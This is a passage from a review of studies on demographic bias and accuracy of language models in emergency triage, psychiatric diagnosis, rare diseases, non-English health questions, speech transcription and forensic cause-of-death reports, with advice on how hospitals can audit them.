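| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8% |

The last column, calculated from the published ratios, is the share of pairs in which the model rated the woman as less urgent, minus the share in which it rated the man as less urgent. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2, the difference could be due to chance.

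If the flips in the third column are random, Nemotron-3-Super's 43.8% is not evidence of a large gender bias. Young and Matthews instead conclude that hiding patients' identities doesn't reduce flips in some models. They could be right, because 63.5% would be surprisingly high variation for a model at temperature zero, and the two versions may have differed in some unnoticed way. Removing the age may also have made the cases harder to judge. Rerunning unchanged cases on all five models would settle the question.

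DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying, even though its flip rate was about the same with and without the patient's details. When its two ratings differed, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. For chest pain, where a lower urgency rating could delay treatment for a heart attack, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. Gemini-3-Flash's ratio for chest pain was 4.8 to 1.

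An audit that only compared outcomes by gender would have missed this, because hospital admission rates for women and men with the same DeepSeek-V3.1 rating differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

The bias also didn't always match the pattern seen in human care. Young and Matthews cite heart attack research that found the widest gap in hospital deaths between women and men among younger patients. Gemini-3-Flash slightly favoured women aged 18 to 44, but among patients over 65, when it rated the man and the woman differently, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.13 times as often as the man. A hospital that tested the model only on younger women would have missed the bias against older women.

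Young and Matthews also changed the gender and the name separately. In DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the gender produced a ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name produced almost no difference in direction. In Gemini-3-Flash, changing either one alone flipped 18% to 19% of ratings, while changing both flipped 11.7%. They suggest that a matching name and gender make the model more stable. However, they ran the single changes through a different provider from the original cases, which might also explain the extra flips.

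Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed results. It lowered Gemini-3-Flash's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek-V3.1's at 2.12. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and it began to rate men as less urgent more often than it did women.

The finding for women has some independent support. Young and Matthews cite an earlier study that used more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux. It found that identical cases received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman.

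### Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use

A counterfactual test can show that a detail changes a patient's priority, but not whether the change would cause harm. Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) therefore used patients' outcomes to judge changes in emergency triage. According to the summary in Young and Matthews's pain audit, the models made harmful changes in response to age and to mentions of psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use or frequent visits, but not in response to race, language or insurance.

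Outcomes are especially useful here because some of these details can be medically relevant. A patient who drinks heavily and has just stopped may be at risk of seizures, so a higher priority could be right. The summary doesn't give effect sizes or how much results varied between reruns, so the study supports testing these groups more than any particular estimate of risk.

Wording may matter as well as facts. Young and Matthews cite a study in which stigmatising language in the notes shifted models towards less aggressive treatment, and more of this language produced a larger shift. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found that some indirect details about patients changed the urgency rating whether they were worded positively or negatively. A hospital that tests the effect of homelessness should therefore include a version of the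 case that mentions stable housing and another that doesn't mention housing.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 352 real emergency visits by children. They added one line at a time about matters such as housing, insurance or psychiatric history, and told the models not to let it affect the urgency rating. Qwen2.5-7B still changed its rating 16.0% of the time. A version that the researchers had trained further on triage cases did so 5.3% of the time, nearly always by a single level. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable.

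The original cases had no extra line, so these rates include any effect of making the text longer. Some of the added lines could also be relevant to the answer, such as arrival by ambulance or a recent hospital stay for a related complaint. The overall rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating bias against a particular group.

### Race, sex and income in psychiatry

Psychiatric diagnosis depends heavily on interpretation, so a patient's background may have more influence. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, using anorexia nervosa, which clinicians often associate with affluent White girls. They wrote clear and ambiguous cases in three styles and put 192 introductions before each case, varying the patient's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and the type of area they lived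 in. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, each had to name a single diagnosis. They tested the two Claude models in February 2026 and the others in October 2025.

In the clear cases, the models almost always diagnosed anorexia, whatever the patient's background. In the ambiguous ones, they diagnosed it most often in Asian patients (46.4%), compared with 25.4% of White patients, 15.6% of Black patients and 7.4% of Latine patients (the study's gender-neutral term for Latinos and Latinas). They diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 20.1% of patients with low incomes and 27.2% of those with high incomes.

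In a study by McCalla and colleagues, the percentage of patients who received a depression diagnosis was 2.5 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely to receive the diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Contrary to the stereotype, the models diagnosed anorexia more often in men (29.8%) than in women (17.5%). Latine patients were the exception, with anorexia diagnoses in 7 of 720 answers about men and 99 of 720 about women.

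The gap in depression diagnoses between White and Black women is so extreme that it needs checking. The models never diagnosed depression in a White woman in 720 answers, but they did so in about half of the answers about White men. Black men had lower odds of the diagnosis than White men, yet the overall rate among Black patients was 62%, so the models must have diagnosed depression in roughly three-quarters or more of the answers about Black women. It would be remarkable if changing only the stated race moved ten models from 0% to 75%. McCalla and colleagues have published the cases, so other researchers can check whether anything else differed.

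It is also unclear which patients received the wrong diagnosis. In one ambiguous case, the patient has lost weight and appetite and become withdrawn after a stressful event, but denies being preoccupied with food or weight and has a normal body image. Depression seems at least as reasonable a diagnosis as anorexia. The study is therefore evidence that background influences the diagnosis, but not that White patients receive the more accurate one.

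McCalla and colleagues didn't rerun identical cases at the same settings, but they compared two very low temperatures on 192 cases, and 97.5% of the diagnoses agreed. Even if every disagreement was in the ambiguous half of those cases, only 5% of the diagnoses there changed, which is far too few to explain the gaps between racial groups. A bigger limitation is that the ambiguous cases appear to use only three clinical texts, so the results may not hold for other patients, however many introductions the researchers tried.

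Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025) tested treatment plans from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical model. Young and Matthews report that the plans changed when a psychiatric case stated or implied the patient's race. McCalla and colleagues describe the same pattern, saying that diagnoses stayed fairly stable but treatment plans got worse. This pattern fits McCalla and colleagues' own results if race affects diagnoses mainly in ambiguous cases.

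Neither account gives the size of the effect or the variation between reruns. Treatment plans are long and can differ in many ways even when the prompt is the same. A hospital that repeats this test should generate several plans for each version and have them graded by clinicians who don't know the patient's race.

### Simulated patients with depression

Models can also misrepresent groups when they simulate patients, for example to create test cases or train staff. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 answer the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, as patients representing 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Keough described each combination in two ways and ran each model 30 times per description, which produced 28,800 responses, then compared the averages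 with data from a large US health survey.

The individual responses looked plausible. Of those with elevated scores, 97.3% satisfied the rule that a diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest. But the models' average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high for every group that Keough could compare with the survey. Among simulated patients, 18.2% scored 10 or more, a common threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of adults in the survey.

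The largest excess, 5.5 points, was for people with low incomes. But in the prompts, these patients were also on Medicaid, and people on Medicaid have higher depression scores than other people with low incomes. When Keough compared the simulated patients with survey respondents who were on Medicaid, the excess fell to 4.2 points, similar to that of other groups.

Some racial and ethnic differences in the survey disappeared in the simulation. Black adults in the survey scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, and Hispanic adults scored 0.24 points higher, but neither gap was distinguishable from zero in the simulation. Differences this small hardly matter for an individual patient, but a researcher using simulated patients to study inequality could wrongly conclude that there was none.

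The 14,400 responses for patients who were not transgender also included no depression scores in the severe range, although the survey's rate of 0.6% would give about 86. This may be partly because the prompt asked for statistically likely symptoms, but that can't explain why the median simulated score was 7 when the survey's median was 2.

Transgender patients received higher scores, and their scores varied more between runs than those of other patients with equally severe symptoms. The survey doesn't identify transgender people, so Keough could not calculate how inaccurate their average scores were.

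Keough measured repeat variation and found that two runs of the same prompt put the patient in different severity categories about a third of the time. The group averages combine many runs, so this variation doesn't explain the errors in those averages, but it does make a single simulated patient unreliable. A hospital that asks a model for test patients with depression should also specify how many must be severe, or its audit may never test the most dangerous cases.

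### Different groups in China

Which groups are most at risk depends partly on the health system. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k and Baichuan2-turbo, three Chinese models that are now old. It used 19 clinical cases and varied the patient's sex, education, income, health insurance and ethnicity (Han Chinese or minority). Each model answered every version 25 times, for a total of 45,600 responses.

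The clearest difference was that the models advised sending uninsured patients to another health facility 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. This difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, though it came mainly from Qwen. Referrals were also 1.1 points more common for minority patients and 0.8 points more common for low-income patients.

Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as a possible refusal to treat people who can't pay. A referral can also mean better care from a specialist, so a hospital that finds a difference in referrals needs to check where the model sends patients and why. The models did not recommend advanced imaging more often for any group, unlike the models in the US study of 1,000 emergency cases.

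Changing a patient's details significantly altered the ranking of the main diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently did worse. In a separate test of 22 statements about patients, the models agreed more strongly with pain treatment for men in two cases, by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The 25 repeats make the averages more precise, but Liu and colleagues didn't report how often the answer changed when the same prompt was repeated.

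### Why the studies disagree

The models' age explains some of the disagreement. Young and Matthews' pain audit cites a study in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender, and a later one in which neither race nor gender affected the pain ratings and opioid recommendations that GPT-4 and Gemini gave for 40 real cases. Young and Matthews also found no significant disadvantage for minority patients in their own tests of newer models. But McCalla and colleagues found racial differences in depression diagnoses from all ten newer models they tested.

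The answer can also depend on how a prompt conveys the patient's identity. In the pain audit, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients' when prompts labeled race explicitly. The effect was weaker when prompts used names instead. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have made models careful when a prompt states a patient's race, though they did not test this. If they are right, an audit that uses only explicit labels could miss a bias that appears when a record only implies the patient's race.

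The same bias can look large or small depending on the type of answer. If a model must name one diagnosis, a slight preference for depression over anorexia can change the answer, while a similar preference might move a pain rating by only a tenth of a point. Cases with an obvious answer can also hide bias, as McCalla and colleagues' clear cases did. In the pain audit, 9 of 17 configurations offered White men an opioid in at least 95% of their answers, so they could hardly offer one to any other group more often.

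Some studies report flip rates without a baseline for how often answers change by chance, so they may count random changes as bias. Others report only consistent differences between groups.

### Which findings have been repeated

The studies agree only partly, because they rarely measure the same decision. The table separates groups with several findings from those whose evidence comes mainly from one study.

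| Patients | Main findings | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Lower urgency in two of five models and in the Bordeaux study; no clear disadvantage in pain ratings | Repeated in triage, but depends on the model |
| People with low incomes | Fewer scans, fewer anorexia diagnoses, slightly more referrals in China | Repeated across different decisions |
| Homeless people | More urgent or invasive care in one study, harmful changes in priority in another | Repeated in emergency care |
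| Black patients | More urgent or invasive care, more depression diagnoses, worse psychiatric treatment plans; no harmful changes in outcome-based triage or worse pain ratings | Repeated in psychiatry, conflicting elsewhere |
| Uninsured people | More referrals in China; no harmful changes in outcome-based triage | Conflicting |
| LGBTQIA+ people | Many more mental health assessments | One large study of nine models |
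| People with a psychiatric history or substance use | Harmful changes in priority | One outcome-based study |
| Latine and Asian patients | Large shifts in eating disorder diagnoses | One study with few clinical texts |

A group's absence from this table is weak evidence that models treat it fairly. *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found 278 medical studies that assessed bias and 757 otherwise eligible ones that didn't. Even in psychiatry, only 21 of 180 studies assessed it. A hospital with limited time could start with women who have chest pain and with homeless patients in emergency care, then test for racial differences in ambiguous psychiatric cases.

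## Rare diseases, other languages and atypical speech

A model can fail a group of patients without reacting to any label. Its training data may have contained little about their disease or little text in their language, or it may receive a transcript that already misrecords their words. Changing a label doesn't reveal either problem, because the model will fail on both versions of a counterfactual pair.

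A deployer has to measure accuracy on real cases from the group and compare it with accuracy on other cases. This comparison is harder to interpret than one within a counterfactual pair, because the cases differ in many ways at once. For example, rare diseases are hard for doctors too.

### How accuracy falls with frequency

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,000 published patient records with confirmed diagnoses. They gave each model only a list of findings, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for the five most likely diseases. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in 100,000. The table shows how often each system ranked the right disease first.

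| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The two small general models score almost as well as the medical one on the less rare diseases, so an average over all cases would hide most of the difference between them. DeepSeek's 22.4% is slightly inflated because it covers only the 849 of 939 ultra-rare cases that the model answered, and the others were harder.

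The matching program, which is not a language model, lost little accuracy on ultra-rare diseases. This suggests that the findings often contain enough information for a diagnosis. However, some disease profiles may draw on the same publications as the test cases, and the program's accuracy fell to 5.2% under the strictest control for this overlap.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a model's overall accuracy limits how much a hospital can gain by showing only confident diagnoses. A model that is right in 4.6% of cases gives 46 correct answers per 1,000, so if the hospital shows the 100 most confident answers, at most 46 can be right, however good the confidence scores are. DeepSeek gives enough correct answers to fill all 100 places, but its confidence scores may not pick them out.

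*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies and found that models ranked the right disease first in 43.3% of cases. Accuracy was 52.0% on a benchmark where 29% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and 21.7% on one where 53% do. Rarity can't fully explain the differences in accuracy, because two benchmarks with similar shares of these diseases also gave very different results.

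One system in the review, which its developers had trained further on rare diseases, provides the clearest evidence that missing data matters. In outside tests, it was right in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in that training and 7.0% when it hadn't. Nguyen and colleagues rated all the results at high risk of bias, mostly because the models may have seen the test cases during training. Real accuracy could therefore be lower.

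Hospital records are also messier than published cases. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted an average of 128 findings per patient from the discharge summaries of 145 people with rare diseases. The best of five open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first 20% of the time and in its top ten 40% of the time. The models did better when the patient's findings resembled the textbook description. A deployer should therefore test the model on patients with unusual forms of a disease, not just one clear example of each disease.

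### Falling back on the common diagnosis

When a patient has a rare disease, a model may name a common one with similar symptoms. This is often a reasonable first guess. Suppose the common disease affects one person in 100 and the rare one affects one in 100,000. Before considering symptoms, the common disease is 1,000 times as likely. If the patient's symptoms are 200 times as likely with the rare disease as with the common one, the common disease is still five times as likely.

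Then a test comes back negative. If that result occurs in only 2% of patients with the common disease but in everyone with the rare one, the rare disease becomes ten times as likely as the common one. A model that ignores the negative result will keep the wrong diagnosis.

Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) tested this kind of stepwise reasoning in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*. They gave four Chinese models from 2025 the histories of 28 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 with relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage. The models gave a first diagnosis, then a final one after receiving the examination and test results.

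For COPD, the first diagnosis was right in 82% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, and the extra results changed little. For relapsing polychondritis, accuracy ranged from 7% to 36% at first and from 25% to 79% with the extra results. An evaluation that supplies all the results at once would miss how weak the models are at the start, when a doctor decides which tests to order.

The researchers identified 61 errors behind the 55 wrong final diagnoses of relapsing polychondritis. In just 9, the model recognised clues to the rare disease but still preferred a common one. It ignored negative findings in 21 and overlooked specific features in 14. Some of those errors may also have led to a common diagnosis, but telling the model to "consider rare diseases" would not fix the way it handles evidence. The study also can't separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity, because each group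 had only one disease and relapsing polychondritis affects several organs.

Another possible cause is that the model settles on a diagnosis too early. Physicians who reviewed 216 failures for *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) found this in 31 of the 108 rare cases and 24 of the 108 common ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Whether models do better on rare or common diseases can depend on the source of the test cases. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten models diagnosed radiology patients, at first from the clinical history alone. On public teaching cases, nine scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones. On routine cases from a Chinese hospital, seven did better on common diseases. Teaching collections favour rare diseases,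 and the models may have been trained on those collections. However, the hospital sample had only 31 rare cases, and five models did better on rare diseases when they were also given images.

### The same question in another language

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HealMed*, tested models on the same 1,000 medical questions in nine languages. Two medical experts checked every translation. Across 14 models, average accuracy on questions with fixed answers was lower than in English by 2 to 4 percentage points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15 in Swahili and 29 in Zulu.

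The averages hide large differences between models. The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with the most digital text. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both averaged about 65% overall, but Qwen's score dropped by 26.8 points and Gemma's by 9.7. The three medical models dropped by 13.6 to 20.8 points, so medical training did not prevent the drop.

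The share of written answers with a poor score was 10% in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. A model graded these answers, and the researchers compared its scores with experts' scores only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Agreement was good in Thai and very weak in Japanese. The percentages for Swahili and Zulu, the two languages with the worst results, are therefore less certain than the accuracy figures.

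A smaller study shows how the gap can affect patients. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. In one, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment, which would risk drug resistance. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines on a scale from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful).

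Five small models that can run offline averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A larger commercial model, accessed through the Gemini API, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. One small model often answered in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. The raters agreed well on correctness but poorly on harm, because one counted unintelligible replies to emergencies as harmful and the other didn't. Depending on how the researchers resolved the disagreement, 25% or 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. The study had only 128 answers, but the gap between the small models and the commercial one is too large for the small sample to matter much. A clinic that chooses a small model because its internet connection is poor can't rely on tests of a large one.

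Answers can also lose information without becoming wrong. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) expanded 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese, varying how formal and how medically literate the writer sounded. All five models left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps when the wording suggested low health literacy. The effect of language differed by model, and Chinese was not always worse. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so an audit that checked only for false statements would have found nothing in that sample.

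### Depression across cultures

A correct translation may still describe an illness in a way that local patients don't. Clinical studies have found that people with depression in several East Asian countries more often report bodily symptoms, such as tiredness or pain, while Western patients more often report sadness or loss of interest. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether models reproduce this pattern. They asked each model to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14 for a depressed person from the US, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India.

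With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and settings matched the clinical pattern. The models mostly chose the same symptoms for everyone. When they could pick only one symptom, Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o favoured tiredness, while DeepSeek favoured low mood. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi moved the results closer to the pattern in 15 of 30 combinations, but the improvement was significant only for DeepSeek, and GPT-4o got worse.

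These models are old, and most were small. The test also measures which symptoms of depression a model associates with a nationality, not whether it recognises depression in a patient. A model that matched the pattern perfectly could still miss depression in a Japanese patient who says she feels worthless. A hospital would learn more by giving the model cases in which depressed patients describe mainly pain, tiredness and poor sleep, and counting how often it suggests depression.

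### A parallel-language probe

A deployer can test the languages its own patients use in the following way.

1. Collect real questions in the patients' language as well as in English, so that the test doesn't consist only of translated English.
2. Have a bilingual clinician translate each question in the other direction and a second one check it against the original. They should keep the patient's level of detail and everyday wording.
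3. Agree on the facts and actions that a good answer must contain, using local guidelines.
4. Run both versions with the same settings, and run the English version twice to measure the instability floor.
5. Have clinicians who read the language grade the answers for errors and omissions, and record which language the model used.

Checking translations matters because translation errors can change scores as much as the language differences being tested. Experts rated the machine translations in *HealMed* at over 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, yet their corrections changed the models' measured accuracy by an average of 4.9 points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. For the best models, the accuracy gap between languages was no larger than these changes.

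For long answers, *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) proposes splitting each answer into parts and comparing the parts one by one, which shows where two versions differ. Auditors still need the required list from step 3 to catch omissions that both versions share.

Suppose the hospital asks 200 questions in each language, and the model gets 18 right only in English and 4 right only in Hausa. Its accuracy is then 7 percentage points lower in Hausa, and McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.4% that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven.

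If the product translates the patient's words before the model sees them, the hospital should test that step too. In the radiology benchmark, machine-translating the Chinese hospital histories into English lowered the average score of all ten models, even those trained mainly on English. Translation of material written for patients may be more reliable. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that leading models from 2025 translated patient leaflets into Haitian Creole as faithfully as into languages with far more training data. However, that result relies on automated measures, and a formal leaflet is easier to translate than a frightened patient's account of chest pain.

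### When the transcript is already wrong

Software that drafts notes from consultations usually transcribes the recording with speech recognition first. The language model then writes the note from the transcript and may never receive the audio. If a patient says "I'm not taking the warfarin" and the transcript drops "not", even a perfect summary of it will state that she takes the drug. The record check will mark the claim as supported because it compares the note with the transcript. The language model can also turn a garbled passage into a fluent sentence, which hides the transcription error.

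For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, through OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition model in 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions included harmful content, such as violence or false claims about people. Inventions were more common in recordings with longer silences and somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia. At a rate of 1% per recording, a consultation made up of 60 such segments would have a 45% chance of containing an invention, if the errors were independent. OpenAI has since released newer transcription models, so these figures should not be used as estimates for current products.

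Vendors often report the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It counts every error equally. For a recording of 1,000 words, a transcript that omits 50 hesitations has a higher error rate (5%) than one that omits a single "not" (0.1%), even though the first may be perfectly safe and the second dangerous.

To measure how transcription errors affect notes, the hospital can ask patients with aphasia, slurred speech, strong accents or long pauses for consent to use their recordings, and have a person correct the machine transcripts. The model then drafts one note from each machine transcript and one from the corrected version, and doctors check both against the audio. If severe errors are much more common in the notes from machine transcripts, the hospital needs better speech recognition, and a different language model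 is unlikely to help. Drafting a second note from each corrected transcript shows how many of the differences are random. Running the same test on other patients' recordings shows whether severe errors are more common for the first group.

### Patients who depart from the usual pattern

*The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) argues that a chatbot can harm some psychiatric patients with an answer that would suit almost anyone else. Models learn which replies usually follow a message, and those replies suit people who mean and understand words in the usual way, which a patient with psychosis may not. If someone writes "The cartel is after me. What should I do?", the usual advice is to call the police or hide. For a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, that advice treats the delusion as real and may strengthen it.

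Garcia and colleagues don't think greater accuracy would solve this. A chatbot usually can't tell from one message whether the cartel exists. Even if it could, it would still have to choose between acknowledging the patient's fear, questioning the belief and gently changing the subject, and the right choice depends on the patient. They conclude that developers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, and propose introducing such chatbots in reversible stages.

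This failure is plausible, but the argument does not measure how often it happens. The argument also rests partly on how language models work in general, whereas the audit of delusional conversations described earlier found large differences between versions of ChatGPT and between the website and the API. Developers can evidently change this behaviour a great deal. A hospital should therefore test its own product, using whole conversations written by psychiatrists in which a delusion emerges gradually. It should also include matching cases in which the danger is real, such as a witness in a drug trial, because a model that treats every frightened person as delusional would be dangerous too.

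### Patients who can't easily object

An error does more harm if nobody notices it. Most patients can tell a doctor that a note lists the wrong drug. Someone with dementia may not remember which drugs they take, and may agree when a doctor reads out the wrong one. A detained person may never see the note, and may have no way to look up the advice or ask another doctor. A patient who doesn't read the language of the record may also be unable to check it.

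There is very little direct evidence about these groups. None of the studies described so far measured a model's error rate for detained people or for people with cognitive impairment, or how often such patients spot a mistake. The concern is based on these patients' circumstances, and the size of the risk is unknown.

Doctors don't always make up for a model's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's answer. When that answer was biased, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The confidence interval is far too wide to show how strong the effect was.

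### Choosing which groups to test first

A hospital can't test every group at once, so it has to rank them. One way is to multiply three estimates: how often the model makes an error, how often such an error would be severe, and how often nobody would notice it in time. Published tests or a small pilot can supply the first, clinicians can judge the second, and planted errors can help estimate the third. The figures below are invented for the hospital that drafts 200,000 notes a year.

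| Patients | Notes a year | Notes with an error | Severe if wrong | Unnoticed if severe | Unnoticed severe errors per 1,000 notes | Per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare disease | 200 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 36 | 7 |
| Aphasia | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 60% | 12 | 12 |
| Detained | 500 | 4% | 20% | 80% | 6.4 | 3 |
| All others | 198,300 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 0.2 | 40 |

Most of the harm falls on the large group, but the hospital's random sample already covers that group well. Of the three small groups, patients with aphasia have the highest yearly total, while those with rare diseases face the highest risk per note. The hospital should look at both columns, since ranking by the total alone would push the smallest groups to the bottom. Some groups will have too few cases for a strict upper limit, so the hospital may need to write extra cases or share results with other hospitals.

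The estimates are least reliable for the groups that researchers have studied least. If the error rate for detained patients were 20% instead of 4%, their yearly total would rise from 3 to 16, the highest of the three small groups. Checking 50 of their notes would usually be enough to tell those rates apart, so a quick pilot could be more useful than a larger test of a group whose risk the hospital already knows.

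## Forensic casework: causes of death, legal capacity and psychiatric reports

There are fewer chances to notice an error in a forensic report than in a hospital note, which a doctor may review at the patient's next visit. The person the report describes may be dead, detained or unable to manage their affairs, and the judges, lawyers and jurors who read it usually can't check the medicine. The editorial *Evaluative complexities in forensic psychology* (2026) warns that people in adversarial proceedings can mistake confidence for validity. This is a risk with language models, which tend to sound confident whether or not they are right.

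### What a court needs from a report

According to Hudon, professional guidance requires a forensic psychiatric report to separate verified facts from unverified ones, state what information is missing and show how the facts lead to the opinion. While a treating doctor's note mostly records what happened and what to do next, a forensic expert must also weigh conflicting accounts, apply a legal test and defend each step under cross-examination.

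A single missing fact can reverse an expert's opinion. Suppose a man attacks a stranger while hearing voices. His file contains a diagnosis of schizophrenia and a blood test showing a large dose of amphetamine, which can also make people hear voices. If a summary left out the blood test, every sentence in it could still be accurate, but an expert who relied on it might tell the court that illness caused the attack. Many legal systems treat illness and drug use very differently. Hudon considers omission the most dangerous error in forensic work because the report still looks complete and balanced. He cites a 2026 pilot of AI-drafted clinical notes in which omissions were the most common error and 19 of 356 notes (5.3%) contained an error that risked harm.

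A report can also mislead through emphasis. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an English police officer who gave Microsoft Copilot a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". Much of the statement might have passed a check against the record, because it drew on what the victim had said. In the United States, an expert witness used ChatGPT for a report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) published details of the prompts behind that report. An audit of forensic work therefore has to cover both the instructions and the output, and the service should keep both. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge told experts in November 2026 to be open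 about using these tools.

### Causes of death in 118 Chinese cases

*Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could determine the cause of death from written findings. The researchers took 118 cases from an official Chinese case library, removed the original experts' analysis and conclusions, and translated the rest into English with DeepL. Between 5 and 15 June 2025, GPT-4o, OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all now old models, each wrote a short coroner's report on every case. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, running on the researchers' own computer, did the same for 30 of the cases. Local models matter to forensic services, which often can't send confidential files to an outside company.

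Two senior forensic pathologists scored each report's reasoning and conclusion from 1 to 5 against the original experts' opinions, without knowing which model had written it. Most scores for the four main models fell between 3 and 5. Their conclusion scores did not differ significantly, but DeepSeek-R1 scored higher for reasoning than GPT-4o and Gemini. The local model identified the main cause of death in 28 of 30 cases (95% interval 79% to 98%).

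The pathologists agreed less about the main models' reasoning (kappa of 0.50 to 0.58) than about the models' conclusions (0.67 to 0.82). A forensic service testing a model's reasoning, which a court will examine closely, therefore needs more precise scoring rules or more than two graders.

The pathologists also looked for six types of hallucination. No report departed from the style of a medical examiner, and only one, from the local model, got stuck repeating itself. The table shows how many reports contained each of the other four types.

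| Type | GPT-4o | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Local model (30 cases) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual error | 27 | 21 | 23 | 26 | 9 |
| Invented information | 11 | 9 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Irrelevant or meaningless text | 13 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| Self-contradiction or flawed logic | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 2 |

The paper's percentages for the four main models don't match a total of 118 cases. For example, it lists GPT-4o's 27 reports with a factual error as 31.9%, but 27 of 118 is 22.9%. All the percentages for these models fit a total of about 85 cases, and the paper doesn't explain why. The local model made factual errors in 30% of its reports, which is clearly worse than the four main models' 18% to 23% if the total is 118, but similar to their 25% to 32% if it is about 85.

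The counts also don't show how many reports contained at least one hallucination, because one report can contain several types. For GPT-4o, the share could be from 23% to 50% of the 118 reports.

In one case, Gemini described scrapes on a dead person's thighs, knees and left elbow as scalds from long immersion in hot water. The microscopic findings ruled out scalding. They showed bleeding that had occurred during life but no heat damage to collagen, a protein in the skin. Investigators who believed Gemini's description might have started looking for someone who had held the victim in hot water.

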